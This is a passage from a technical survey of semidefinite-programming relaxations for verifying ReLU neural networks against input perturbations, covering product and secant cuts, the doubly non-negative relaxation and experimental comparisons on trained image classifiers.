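This is an example of the reformulation-linearisation technique (RLT), which multiplies two linear inequalities that every real solution satisfies, expands the product, and replaces each product of unknowns with its entry in P. The resulting inequality, called a product cut, is valid because the product of two non-negative numbers is non-negative. The basic SDP already contains some product cuts, such as (x − l)(u − x) ≥ 0 for each input, but not the one that yields the chord.

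### Product cuts between and within layers

Lan and colleagues start from the SDP with triangle cuts and multiply its activation bounds systematically. Let y be a value in one layer, between p and q, and let z be the activation of an unstable neuron in the next layer, between 0 and u. Let z′ be another unstable neuron in the same layer as z, with pre-activation s′ between l′ and u′ and chord slope k′. Their cuts are then:

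| Inequalities multiplied | Resulting cut |
|---|---|
| y ≥ p and z ≥ 0 | P[yz] ≥ pP[z] |
| y ≤ q and z ≥ 0 | P[yz] ≤ qP[z] |
| y ≥ p and z ≤ u | P[yz] ≤ pP[z] + uP[y] − pu |
| z ≥ 0 and z′ ≤ u′ | P[zz′] ≤ u′P[z] |
| z ≥ 0 and the chord of z′ | P[zz′] ≤ k′(P[s′z] − l′P[z]) |

The first three cuts connect neighbouring layers. In the basic SDP, the ReLU constraint on z fixes only a weighted sum of the entries P[yz], so one entry can be far too large if another compensates for it. These cuts limit each entry separately. If z has a single input y with weight 1 and no bias, then P[yz] = P[z²], and the second cut becomes the output bound P[z²] ≤ uP[z], which recovers the chord for intervals with l + u ≤ 0.

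The last two cuts connect neurons within a layer and are the first constraints to limit P[zz′] directly. Lan and colleagues also apply the fourth type of cut to pairs of inputs, which is valid if the inputs cannot be negative, as with pixel brightness.

Their list is missing one combination, the product of y ≤ q and z ≤ u, which is equally valid and gives a second lower limit on P[yz].

The number of cuts grows with the square of the layer width. For a pair of layers with m and n neurons, there are 3mn cuts between the layers and 2n(n − 1) within the second layer. With 100 neurons in each layer, that makes 49,800 cuts for the pair.

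### Which products add nothing

Multiplying an inequality by itself never tightens the relaxation, because the resulting constraint only requires the square of a linear expression to be non-negative, which positive semidefiniteness already guarantees.

The product of a neuron's chord and its own activation is also redundant. The chord is u(s − l) − (u − l)z ≥ 0, and multiplying it by z and replacing sz with z² gives −l · z(u − z) ≥ 0. Since l is negative, this is equivalent to the output bound z(u − z) ≥ 0, which Lan and colleagues already impose on every hidden layer. They therefore keep only the products of one neuron's chord and another neuron's activation, which are not redundant.

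Ma and Sojoudi reach a much broader conclusion. They prove that a product cut follows from the basic SDP, and infer that adding convex cuts by RLT only increases computation time. This seems to contradict Lan and colleagues, but the proof covers a small family. Ma and Sojoudi multiply only the two linear constraints that define a ReLU, z ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0, and only for one neuron at a time. That gives three products:

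- z² ≥ 0, which positive semidefiniteness implies
- zv ≥ 0, which the product constraint zv = 0 implies
- v² ≥ 0, which positive semidefiniteness also implies

Their proof concerns the third. None of the three uses an activation bound or involves two different neurons. All of the cuts in the table above do one or the other, so both papers can be right about the cuts they examine. But the inference about RLT in general is wrong, because the chord is a product cut and it tightens the SDP.

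Ma and Sojoudi leave out products of different neurons because those do not appear in the original quadratic program. But P has entries for them, and positive semidefiniteness connects these entries to the first row. The two-neuron network without biases shows that they matter. At the SDP's optimum, in the plane whose first axis is **e**,

**v₁** = (0.21ε, −0.5ε) and **v₂** = (0.21ε, 0.5ε).

In the SDP's optimal solution, the vectors for v₁ and v₂ have an inner product of about −0.21ε². For an actual input, v₁ and v₂ are nonnegative, so their product is too. The cut P[v₁v₂] ≥ 0 therefore excludes this solution. Since the SDP has no other optimal matrix on this network, the cut lowers the bound below 2.41ε.

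Lan and colleagues also consider this cut, as part of the product of all the inequalities v ≥ 0 in a layer, but discard it as weaker than positive semidefiniteness. This is true for a neuron paired with itself but not for two different neurons. In the same example, the SDP's optimum already satisfies every cut in their table, so adding them all leaves the bound at 2.41ε, while adding the discarded cut would reduce it.

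They discard two other products for similar reasons: the product of two chords, and the lower limit on the product of two values in the same layer. Again, positive semidefiniteness covers only the case where both factors belong to the same neuron. For example, the SDP allows P[x₁x₂] = −⅛ for two inputs between 0 and 1.

The pairwise constraint that Azuma and colleagues leave out of DeepSDP belongs to the same family. In terms of z and v, it reads

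P[z₁v₂] + P[z₂v₁] ≥ 0,

the sum of two product cuts. Requiring each term to be non-negative is at least as strong. On the two-neuron network, though, both terms are already positive at the SDP's optimum, so neither version helps there.

Brown and colleagues prove that a much larger family of cuts is redundant, but in a stronger relaxation. They give each inequality's slack (the amount by which it holds) its own row in P, and add two constraints: the linear equation that defines the slack, and the square of that equation. The product of two inequalities is then a single entry of P, so if all entries must be non-negative, every such product cut holds automatically.

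### Adding the largest weights first

Lan and colleagues add their cuts in stages. They use only the cuts between layers, because the weights give them a way to estimate which of these matter, and they have no comparable way to rank the cuts within a layer. For each neuron, they rank the inputs by the absolute value of their weights and start with a fixed fraction of them, taking the largest first. They add three cuts for each selected input. If the resulting bound does not certify the image, they increase the fraction and solve again. Each set of cuts contains the previous one, so the bound cannot get worse.

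One example is the neuron ReLU(0.5y₁ − y₂ + 0.1), whose inputs lie between 0 and 1. Adding only the cuts for y₂, whose weight is larger in magnitude, gives a feasible region close to the one with all the cuts.

The ordering ignores how much each input can vary. An input with weight 1 and a range of 0.01 moves the pre-activation far less than one with weight 0.5 and a range of 1, but its cuts come first. Multiplying each weight by the width of the input's interval would be an easy correction.

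To see how many cuts are worth adding, Lan and colleagues generated random networks with two inputs, two outputs and 4, 6, 8 or 10 hidden layers of 15 neurons each. They used the SDP to enclose the set of possible outputs in a polygon, adding from 0% to 100% of the cuts in steps of 10%. At 0%, the SDP has only the triangle cuts. They measured how much the polygon shrank and how much longer the solver took as they added cuts.

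Adding more cuts always shrank the region, but the gains diminished while the running time grew faster and faster. Most of the improvement came from the first 20% of cuts, which in the ten-layer network is 1,215 of the 6,075 cuts between hidden layers. The same percentage of cuts helped deeper networks more, partly because the SDP without product cuts was looser for them. Results were similar for three-layer networks with 10 to 100 neurons per layer.

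The experiment used only one network for each depth, and the weights were random, so the results could differ on trained networks. The results support stopping at 20%, but the experiment did not compare the weight ordering with a random ordering, so it does not show how much of the early gain comes from choosing the largest weights.

### Secant cuts for the missing upper limit

Product cuts tighten the SDP indirectly. Ma and Sojoudi instead approximate the constraint that the relaxation drops, which is the upper limit on the block of products in P. For any weighted sum t of inputs and activations with fixed coefficients, this limit requires P[t²] ≤ P[t]², which a convex program cannot include.

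As with the activation bounds, if t lies between two numbers a and c, the secant of the parabola gives the valid limit

P[t²] ≤ (a + c)P[t] − ac.

The secant exceeds P[t]² by at most ¼(c − a)². Dividing the range of t into shorter pieces and drawing a secant for each one reduces this error. Using Q division points to make equal pieces reduces the largest error by a factor of (Q + 1)². Ma and Sojoudi prove that equal pieces also minimise the total area between the secants and the parabola.

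Every real solution lies in one of the pieces and satisfies that piece's secant. An SDP cannot contain the condition "at least one of these inequalities holds", because that condition is not convex. The method therefore looks for a single linear inequality that holds on every piece but that the current solution violates. This search is itself a linear program. The whole procedure runs as follows:

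1. Solve the basic SDP. From its block of products, subtract the products of the first-row entries. The difference is zero if the solution has rank one.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of this difference and keep those with eigenvalues above a threshold. Each one supplies the coefficients for a sum t on which the solution violates the missing limit.
3. For each t, solve two more SDPs to find its smallest and largest values, and divide that range into equal pieces.
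4. Solve the linear program that searches for a cut. If it finds one, add it.
5. Solve the SDP again with all the cuts found so far, and return to step 2.

(In step 2, the paper takes the difference with the opposite sign. That matrix has no positive eigenvalues, so the version above must be what Ma and Sojoudi intend.)

On the two-neuron network without biases, the difference has one non-zero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector gives t = x₂ + ½z₁ − ½z₂ up to scale. Here t ranges from −2ε to 2ε. At the SDP's optimum, P[t] = 0 and P[t²] = 2.25ε². A single secant over the whole range allows P[t²] up to 4ε² when P[t] = 0, so it does not exclude this solution. If the range is divided at zero, the secant on each half requires P[t²] to be at most 0 when P[t] = 0, so the solution violates both constraints.

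That does not yet produce a cut, because a linear inequality that holds on both halves also holds for any average of one solution from each, and such an average can have P[t] = 0 and P[t²] as large as 4ε². A useful cut has to involve other entries of P. Splitting the range of x₂ at zero, which earlier lowered the SDP bound to about 2.19ε, shows that such cuts can exist. The inequality z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2.19ε is valid for the whole network and removes the solution with a margin of 2.41ε. But its proof relies on positive semidefiniteness on each half, and the linear program in step 4 can contain only linear constraints, so it may miss cuts of this kind.

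Brown and colleagues describe the method as equivalent to spatial branch-and-bound, which divides the range of a continuous quantity and treats each part as a separate problem. The pieces in Ma and Sojoudi's method correspond to these parts, but Ma and Sojoudi combine them into cuts for one SDP instead of solving an SDP for each piece.

### What the convergence result covers

Ma and Sojoudi prove that the bound never increases from one round to the next and never falls below the true maximum. They also give two conditions under which a newly found cut makes the bound strictly smaller. The first is that the number of division points tends to infinity. The second is that the vector of output weights lies in the null space of P, which they expect to happen often in large networks. But multiplying the first row of P by that vector gives the margin, so the second condition can hold only when the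 current bound is exactly zero.

They then state that the bound converges to the true maximum if the eigenvalue threshold is zero and the numbers of rounds and division points both tend to infinity. Their proof derives this from the earlier results, which do not seem sufficient, because a sequence can decrease at every step and still converge to a value above the true maximum. Even if the statement is correct, it does not bound the error after ten rounds with 5 or 20 division points, the settings they tested.

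### Cost and results

In the Iris experiments described earlier, the method worked well with few division points. On the network with 15 hidden layers, 5 points were enough to certify 60% of the inputs, and certifying all of them took 20 points.

Ma and Sojoudi also tested an alternative that penalises violations of the missing limit in the objective, but only in the direction of the output weights. It certified no inputs at 10 or 15 layers. At 10 layers, it reduced the sum of the squared perpendicular parts of the Gram vectors from 31 to 20. The secant cuts reduced this sum only to 27 but certified 80% of the inputs, so a solution closer to rank one does not guarantee a better bound.

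The algorithm is slow for such small problems. Each of five inputs to the ten-layer network took between 143 and 166 seconds, and the search for cuts took about 60% of that time. The search's linear program has to represent every entry of P, and the number of entries grows with the square of the number of neurons. Ma and Sojoudi suggest that a specialised solver could exploit the sparsity of this program, and they acknowledge that the whole algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

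### Fewer directions

In *Iteratively Enhanced Semidefinite Relaxations for Efficient Neural Network Verification*, Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio attribute the poor scaling to the full-size SDP and the large number of cuts. They impose the missing limit on only one weighted sum per pair of neighbouring layers. For the last pair, that sum is the margin plus terms for active neurons that cancel on every real input.

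The algorithm starts from an SDP bound B and finds the feasible matrix whose margin vector is closest to B**e**. A real input with margin m has margin vector m**e**, which is at distance B − m from B**e**. If the smallest distance is d, no real input has a margin above B − d, so the algorithm lowers B by d and repeats. Each round solves one SDP of about the same size as the layer-by-layer SDP, and a verifier can also include product cuts.

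Looking only at the margin can miss the problem. In the two-neuron network, the perpendicular parts of **z₁** and **z₂** are ½ε and −½ε, so they cancel in the sum. The margin vector is therefore exactly 2.41ε**e**, the distance d is zero, and the bound does not change. Ma and Sojoudi make a related objection to the penalty method, arguing that the basic SDP's solution is likely to already satisfy the limit in the direction of the output weights.

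Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio, in *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification*, choose one direction for each neuron instead. Without the bias term, the product constraint of a neuron with weights w contains the quadratic expression z² − Σ wᵢyᵢz. The matrix of this expression has a single negative eigenvalue,

½(1 − √(1 + ‖w‖²)),

so the expression equals a positive multiple of one square minus a positive multiple of another, t². Positive semidefiniteness handles the positive square correctly. If P[t²] also equalled P[t]² for every neuron, the first row would satisfy z(z − s) ≤ 0. Together with z ≥ 0 and z ≥ s, that makes z the real activation, and the relaxation is exact.

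One secant for each neuron limits P[t²]. Each secant is an ordinary linear constraint, and no search for cuts is needed. Branch-and-bound can then divide the range of t, which shortens the secants. Repeated division reduces the error to zero in principle, but each division adds another SDP to solve.

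## Requiring non-negative entries in the lifted matrix

Brown and colleagues propose a relaxation that replaces many product cuts with the single requirement that no entry of P be negative. Under a stricter condition on P, they obtain a convex problem whose optimal value is the true maximum margin.

### An exact convex formulation

Brown and colleagues split each pre-activation s into the activation z and the negative part v = max(−s, 0), so that s = z − v and zv = 0. They split each input coordinate in the same way and add a slack variable for each input limit, such as ε − x for the limit x ≤ ε. P has one row for the constant 1 and one for each of these quantities. Its constraints are:

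- the first row satisfies every linear equation of the network and every equation that defines a slack
- P also satisfies the square of each of these equations
- P[zv] = 0 for every split quantity
- P is completely positive

A matrix is completely positive if it is a sum of terms **yy**ᵀ in which every entry of **y** is non-negative. Any positive semidefinite matrix is also a sum of terms **yy**ᵀ, but **y** may have negative entries.

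To see why this formulation has no gap, let ξₖ be the entry of the k-th vector in the row for 1. The squares of these numbers add up to 1. Suppose one of the linear equations requires some weighted sum to equal c, and let Vₖ be the value of that sum in the k-th vector. The first row gives Σ ξₖVₖ = c, and the squared equation gives Σ Vₖ² = c². Therefore

Σ (Vₖ − cξₖ)² = c² − 2c² + c² = 0,

so every vector satisfies the equation once we divide it by ξₖ. The condition P[zv] = 0 says that a sum of non-negative products is zero, so each product is zero and each vector satisfies the ReLU. Every vector with ξₖ > 0 thus describes a permitted input with its real activations, and vectors with ξₖ = 0 do not affect the first row. The first row is a weighted average of real network states. The margin is linear, so its value at the average cannot exceed the largest real margin.

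Brown and colleagues derive the result from a general theorem Burer proved in 2009. The optimal matrix need not have rank one. In one of their examples, a small network gives its worst output at all four corners of a square of inputs. They solved a relaxation of the exact problem, got the right value to within 0.0002, and split the solution into four terms, one per corner.

### Why the exact problem stays hard

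Exact verification is NP-complete, and the new problem is only polynomially larger than the network, so an efficient algorithm for the new problem would prove P = NP. Complete positivity is the only nonlinear constraint, so it is what makes the problem hard. Zhang and colleagues point out that even testing whether a given matrix is completely positive is NP-hard.

The dual problem is just as hard. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes every quadratic inequality without linear or constant terms that holds between the pre-activations sᵢ and the activations of n neurons. For a fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the pre-activations and activations are linear functions of the absolute values |sᵢ|, so the inequality becomes a condition on a quadratic form in |sᵢ|. The inequality is valid if and only if,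 for each of the 2ⁿ patterns, this form is non-negative for all non-negative values of its variables. The matrix of such a form is called copositive, and the copositive matrices form the dual cone of the completely positive matrices.

Only the ReLU and its flipped version, −ReLU(−s), satisfy all these inequalities. A quadratic form has the same value at (s, z) and (−s, −z), so it cannot distinguish the two functions. P has a row for the constant 1, so the relaxation can include the linear constraint z ≥ 0, which rules out the flipped version.

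### The doubly non-negative relaxation

The tractable relaxation that takes the least computation keeps only two consequences of complete positivity, that P is positive semidefinite and that its entries are non-negative. This doubly non-negative relaxation is the lowest level of a hierarchy of SDPs that Parrilo constructed in 2000. Higher levels approximate the completely positive matrices more closely but take more computation.

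Non-negative entries mean that no two Gram vectors form an angle above 90°. Complete positivity also requires that a single rotation, possibly in a higher-dimensional space, can make all coordinates of all the vectors non-negative. For matrices with up to four rows, the two conditions are equivalent.

Doubly non-negative and completely positive matrices differ from five rows on. One example is the matrix P for five quantities in a ring, with 1 on the diagonal, 0.6 for neighbours and 0 for all other pairs. Its entries are non-negative and its smallest eigenvalue is about 0.03, so it is doubly non-negative. If it were completely positive, the zeros would force each vector **y** in its decomposition to have at most two non-zero entries, a and b, in neighbouring positions. Since 2ab ≤ a² + b², summing over the vectors would show that twice the sum of the five neighbour entries is at most the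 sum of the diagonal. But twice the neighbour sum is 6 and the diagonal sum is 5, so P is not completely positive.

The relaxation is much larger than the basic SDP. For the network with 784 inputs and 350 hidden neurons, the basic SDP's matrix has 1,135 rows. Splitting every quantity and adding the input slacks gives a matrix with 3,837 rows and about 7.4 million distinct entries, each with its own inequality.

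The squared equations also make P singular, because each one sets **a**ᵀP**a** to zero for some nonzero vector **a**. No feasible matrix is then positive definite, which causes the same problem for interior-point solvers described earlier for deep networks. Since v and the slacks are linear functions of the other quantities, a solver can drop their rows and write the constraints on their products as linear inequalities on the remaining entries.

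### The two-neuron network again

On the two-neuron network without biases, the cut P[v₁v₂] ≥ 0 excludes the basic SDP's optimum, although Lan and colleagues discard such cuts as weaker than positive semidefiniteness. For two different neurons, positive semidefiniteness only limits the size of the entry:

|P[vᵢvⱼ]| ≤ √(P[vᵢ²] · P[vⱼ²]).

With the vector lengths at that optimum, it would allow values down to −0.29ε², and the actual entry is about −0.21ε².

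Adding the cut lowers the bound from 2.41ε to 4ε/√3, or about 2.31ε. The full doubly non-negative relaxation lowers it further, because it also contains the products of v₁ and v₂ with the input slacks.

To compute that bound, we set ε = 1. Swapping the neurons and reversing the sign of x₂ leaves the problem unchanged, so averaging any optimal matrix with its mirror image gives another optimal matrix. In this average, **x₂** is perpendicular to **e** and **x₁**. The vector **zᵢ** + **vᵢ** represents |sᵢ| and has the same length as **sᵢ**, because **zᵢ** and **vᵢ** are perpendicular. By symmetry, **z₁** + **v₁** = **r** + **q** and **z₂** + **v₂** = **r** − **q**, where **q** is perpendicular to **e**, **x₁** and **r**, and **r** is perpendicular to **x₂**. The squared lengths of **r** and **q** sum to at most 2. The margin is x₁ + r, where x₁ and r are the projections of **x₁** and **r** onto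 **e**.

Non-negativity of the entry for v₂ and the slack 1 − x₂ gives r − x₁ ≥ ‖**x₂**‖² − ⟨**x₂**, **q**⟩. The best choice for **x₂** has length 1 and points along **q**. If q now denotes the length of **q**, then x₁ ≤ r − 1 + q and r ≤ √(2 − q²), so the margin is at most

2√(2 − q²) − 1 + q.

This is largest at q² = 0.4, where it equals √10 − 1, or about 2.16. The following vectors attain it:

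| Vector | Along **e** | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x₁** | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0 |
| **x₂** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **z₁** | 1.08 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| **z₂** | 1.08 | 0.22 | −0.82 |
| **v₁** | 0.18 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| **v₂** | 0.18 | −0.22 | 0.18 |

If we split each input into ½(**e** + **x**) and ½(**e** − **x**), all the required products are non-negative. The bounds for this network, in multiples of ε, are:

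| Relaxation | Bound |
|---|---|
| Triangle LP | 3 |
| Basic SDP | 2.41 |
| Basic SDP with P[v₁v₂] ≥ 0 | 2.31 |
| Doubly non-negative | 2.16 |
| Completely positive (exact) | 2 |

Zhang and colleagues plot the regions that the two semidefinite relaxations allow for the same network, and the doubly non-negative region lies strictly inside the other.

### What the triangle cut does not enforce

According to Brown and colleagues, the triangle cut constrains only the average of the states that make up P. Complete positivity, together with the input limits, keeps each state's pre-activation between l and u and makes each state satisfy the ReLU. The doubly non-negative relaxation guarantees neither property, because its terms may still have negative entries.

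Non-negative entries do make the triangle cut redundant in the first hidden layer if the input set is a box and the bounds come from interval arithmetic. In that case, u − s and s − l are sums of input slacks with non-negative weights, so their products with z, with v and with each other cannot be negative. Since sz = z² and sv = −v², two of these products become

P[z²] ≤ uP[z] and P[v²] ≤ −lP[v].

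The bound on z² is the output bound from the single-neuron case, which implies the chord when l + u ≤ 0. The bound on v² is the same bound applied to −s, which lies between −u and −l, and it implies the chord when l + u ≥ 0. For a stable neuron, one of these bounds forces v or z to be zero.

On a network with one hidden layer, the doubly non-negative relaxation is therefore at least as tight as the triangle LP with interval bounds. In deeper layers, the argument requires slack variables for the upper bounds on the hidden activations. Brown and colleagues leave these out of their basic formulation but allow them as additional constraints.

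### Repeated nonlinearities

*Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) derives DeepSDP's optional pairwise constraints from the fact that all neurons apply the same function, whose slope between any two points lies in [0, 1]. The constraints can couple neurons in different layers, and Fazlyab and colleagues expect this to help most in deep networks. Each constraint reduces to P[zᵢvⱼ] + P[zⱼvᵢ] ≥ 0, so it holds automatically in the doubly non-negative relaxation, where neither entry can be negative.

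Brown and colleagues replace the constraint with two separate ones, zᵢvⱼ ≥ 0 and zⱼvᵢ ≥ 0, and call the two forms equivalent. They are equivalent for real inputs but not for entries of P. Take an input x between −1 and 1 and the neurons ReLU(2x) and ReLU(3x + 1). With a unit vector **f** perpendicular to **e**, the following vectors satisfy the ReLU constraints and the pairwise constraint:

**x** = **f**, **z₁** = **e** + **f**, **v₁** = **e** − **f**, **z₂** = 2**e** + **f**, **v₂** = **e** − 2**f**.

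Here P[z₁v₂] = −1 and P[z₂v₁] = 1. Their sum is zero, as the original constraint permits, but one of the entries is negative.

Vahedi Noori and colleagues examine a wider set of constraints based on the same slope limits. In terms of z and v, each constraint requires a sum of products zᵢvⱼ with non-negative weights to be non-negative. The weights for zᵢvⱼ and zⱼvᵢ may differ, so this set includes the constraints that each product is non-negative on its own. They prove that their complete set contains all of these slope constraints.

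### How much the ablation tests show

Brown and colleagues tested the doubly non-negative relaxation on 100 random networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of 10 neurons and one output. It usually gave the tightest bound and was often exact. DeepSDP and the SDP of Batten and colleagues were sometimes exact, but the basic SDP never was. All three had median gaps orders of magnitude larger than that of the doubly non-negative relaxation.

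They also removed one group of constraints at a time. Without the non-negative entries, the relative error ranged from 243 to 51,000. Without the squares of the network equations, it ranged from 63 to 40,000. Zhang and colleagues cite the first result as evidence that non-negative entries are among the most important constraints.

These figures overstate what non-negativity adds to the basic SDP. Brown and colleagues' formulation limits the length of its input vectors only by requiring the product of the slacks ε − x and ε + x to be non-negative. Without this requirement, the vectors can be arbitrarily long, and the bound is infinite whenever some activation can raise the margin. The errors of the reduced problem therefore probably depend on where the solver stopped. The basic SDP avoids this because it limits its input vectors directly.

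Brown and colleagues rewrite the basic SDP in a form that is looser than the original, although they call the two equivalent. Their version has separate rows for z and v but omits the squared network equations. For x between −1 and 1 and z = ReLU(x), the basic SDP allows at most z = ½ at x = 0. The rewritten version also allows **z** = 0.9**e** + 0.3**f** and **v** = 0.9**e** − 2.7**f**, which gives z = 0.9. These satisfy z − v = x in the first row of the matrix but not as vectors. If the experiments used the rewritten version, part of the gap reported for the basic SDP comes from the rewriting.

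### The 2026 tests

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison in August 2026 on random networks with the same two inputs. They varied the width of a single hidden layer and, separately, the number of four-neuron hidden layers. They tested 100 networks for each configuration and computed the true values with an exact mixed-integer solver. The basic SDP became looser as the networks grew wider or deeper, while the doubly non-negative relaxation was exact in all but two instances.

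They did not report LP bounds, but the argument about the first hidden layer shows that, with interval bounds, an LP could not have been tighter on the networks with one hidden layer. On the two-neuron network, the relaxation gives a bound of 2.16ε when the true maximum is 2ε, so it is not always exact even at this size. Slightly different output weights would leave that gap almost unchanged, so the relaxation can be inexact even when the network is not perfectly symmetric. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the relaxation is often exact on larger, trained networks.

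To avoid storing P, they gave each Gram vector only two coordinates and optimised them directly, a method they call (DNN)². This is the Burer–Monteiro approach that Zhang used for the basic SDP, with added constraints that keep all inner products non-negative. On the networks with 10 hidden neurons, it found the exact value in 95% of cases. Depending on the configuration, it reached the optimum of the doubly non-negative relaxation in 84% to 100% of cases.

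If the relaxation is exact, a rank-one optimal solution exists, so two coordinates are enough. Otherwise, two may be too few. On the two-neuron network, every optimal matrix has rank at least three, so the method cannot reach the relaxation's optimum. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding coordinates when needed, but they have not yet developed a procedure for doing so with this relaxation.

The timing tests used networks with k inputs and k hidden layers of k neurons, all weights equal to 1, and a single permitted input. The interior-point solver's running time grew roughly with the cube of the problem size, and the solver ran out of memory at k = 11. (DNN)² was slower than the interior-point solver on the smallest networks, but its running time grew about linearly. These problems are trivial to verify because only one input is permitted, so the tests measure only the time and memory each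 method needs.

### When the computed value is a proven bound

The search in (DNN)² can stop at a local maximum below the true maximum, so the value it returns is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the margin. A verifier that used this value as a bound could certify an unsafe input. The value is a guaranteed bound only if a set of dual multipliers, one for each constraint, makes a certain matrix positive semidefinite.

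For the basic SDP, the multipliers at a solution are unique under a mild condition, so computing them shows whether the solution is optimal. When the entries must be non-negative, many sets of multipliers can fit the same solution, and the set the solver returns may fail the test even when the solution is optimal. Zhang and colleagues therefore search for the multipliers that maximize the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix. In their experiments, this test never certified a suboptimal solution. In 0.075% of cases, the value was exact but the search timed out before it found a certificate.

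This search is an SDP of the same size as the one that (DNN)² avoids, and Zhang and colleagues solved it with an interior-point method. Proving a bound therefore still takes about as much computation as solving the relaxation directly. They point out that the search can stop as soon as it finds any valid certificate, and they leave a faster version to future work.

A dual solution whose matrix is not quite positive semidefinite can still give a proven bound. If the matrix's smallest eigenvalue is −δ and the diagonal entries of every feasible P sum to at most T, then adding δT to the dual value gives a valid upper bound. A negative corrected value is enough for certification.

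## What was measured on trained networks

Four papers published between 2018 and 2022 compared semidefinite and linear bounds on trained image classifiers under maximum-norm perturbations. Newer verifiers have made their rankings out of date, but the measurements are still useful. The later papers tested the same networks with other activation bounds, cuts and solvers, so one can estimate what each of these contributed.

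### Three ways of training (2018)

Raghunathan and colleagues tested three fully connected MNIST classifiers at ε = 0.1. Two of them have a single hidden layer of 500 neurons. Training for the first penalised a bound on the gradient of the network's output, and training for the second minimised an LP-based bound on the error under attack. The third has hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons and was trained on adversarial examples with ε = 0.3. None of the three training procedures used the SDP.

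The table gives the share of 1,000 random test images that each method failed to certify. The attack row gives the error rate that a gradient-based attack caused, so no sound method can go below it.

| Method | Gradient-regularised | LP-trained | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Basic SDP | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| LP | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Gradient bound | 35% | 93% | – |

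The LP and gradient bounds each did well on the network trained to minimise that bound, but failed almost completely on the network trained for the other. The SDP left 20% of examples uncertified on each network, fewer than either specialised bound left on its own network.

The proportion of neurons that can switch between on and off for a typical input explains much of the LP's result. It is 75% in the gradient-regularised network and 20% in the LP-trained one. The LP-trained network has about 400 stable neurons, on which the basic SDP is loose. The SDP still certified about 20 more of the 1,000 images than the LP did on that network, so the benefit of coupling neurons must have outweighed the looseness on stable ones.

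Weak activation bounds cannot explain the LP's 97%, because interval arithmetic gives exact bounds for a single hidden layer. Weak bounds may explain part of the 100% on the deeper network, where both relaxations used interval bounds.

On the gradient-regularised network, an exact mixed-integer solver from the same period left 30% of images uncertified, 10 percentage points more than the SDP. An exact solver with unlimited time certifies every robust image, so this one presumably ran out of time on many of them. On convolutional networks, the same solver left only 4.4% uncertified after LP-based training and 7.2% after adversarial training. Changing the architecture therefore reduced the certified error more than switching from LP to SDP did on the LP-trained network.

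The images that the SDP failed to certify were close to being misclassified. After the attack, the right class led the nearest wrong class by 1.2 on average, compared with 4.5 on the certified images. Raghunathan and colleagues suspected that stronger attacks would succeed on some of them. Later results on the adversarially trained network suggest that most of these images were robust.

### A solver for larger networks (2020)

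An interior-point solver's memory use grows with the fourth power of the number of neurons, reaching about 10 petabytes for 10,000 neurons. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues avoid this in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* by working only with the dual. Their solver, SDP-FO, takes gradient steps on the multipliers to minimise the dual value after correcting it for any negative eigenvalue of the dual matrix.

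Each step needs the eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue. The solver approximates it by multiplying the matrix with vectors, and each multiplication takes about as much work as a few passes through the network. The solver never stores the matrix, so its memory use grows linearly with the number of neurons. Any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, so the solver can stop early. For the final bound, Dathathri and colleagues compute the eigenvalue with an exact method. This takes 5 minutes on a large convolutional network, compared with 0.2 seconds for the approximation.

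They ran the triangle LP and SDP-FO on 500 test images, at ε = 0.1 for MNIST (0.05 for the ordinarily trained network) and ε = 2/255 for CIFAR-10. The table gives certified accuracy, and the attack column gives its upper limit:

| Network | Attack | LP | SDP-FO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient-regularised | 86.4% | 39.5% | 85.2% |
| MNIST, LP-trained | 81.2% | 79.4% | 80.2% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 93.4% | 26.6% | 91.0% |
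| MNIST, MLP-Adv-B | 84.0% | 33.2% | 79.2% |
| MNIST, ordinarily trained | 46.6% | 1.8% | 28.0% |
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 95.2% | 0.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 53.0% | 5.8% | 39.6% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 55.6% | 26.8% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 64.0% | 2.2% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 62.0% | 20.4% | 46.0% |

The first three are the networks from 2018. The paper's best-known results, the rises from 1% to 88% and from 6% to 40%, are for CNN-A-Adv and CNN-A-Mix. Both are convolutional networks with about 200,000 parameters and 10,000 neurons, and neither was trained to make verification easier. The baseline for both is a single triangle LP without branch-and-bound, so the figures compare two relaxations and give little information about the best linear verifiers of the time.

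Dathathri and colleagues seem to have mistakenly listed an exact mixed-integer solver's certified accuracy on MLP-Adv-B as 34.4%. The network appears to be the adversarially trained one with two hidden layers of 100 neurons that Salman and colleagues tested, and they reported 34.37% as the exact solver's upper bound on the *error*. The certified accuracy would then be about 65.6%, which reduces the SDP's lead over the exact solver from 45 percentage points to 14.

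The training method affects certified accuracy less with the SDP than with the LP. Between the two versions of CNN-A for CIFAR-10, certified accuracy differs by 21 percentage points with the LP and 8 with the SDP.

The SDP does worse on CNN-B, which has about 2 million parameters and 20,000 neurons. It stays 31 points below the attack limit on CNN-B-Adv, compared with 13 on CNN-A-Mix. In preliminary experiments the gap grew further with network size. On a few small problems, the bounds from SDP-FO were only slightly worse than those from MOSEK, an interior-point solver, so the relaxation caused most of the remaining gap there. The same comparison was impossible on the convolutional networks because an interior-point solver does not fit into memory, so part of the gap on CNN-B may come from SDP-FO.

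SDP-FO can also bound a quantity that is quadratic in the activations, which an LP or a mixed-integer solver cannot do without a further relaxation. Dathathri and colleagues used it on a decoder with about 10,000 neurons that generates images of digits from a short latent vector. They wanted to prove that small changes to this vector keep the squared distance between the generated and the original image below a threshold. SDP-FO verified half of the samples at a perturbation of about 0.5 standard deviations, roughly 50 times the size at which interval arithmetic verified half.

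### Triangle cuts on shallow and deep networks (2021)

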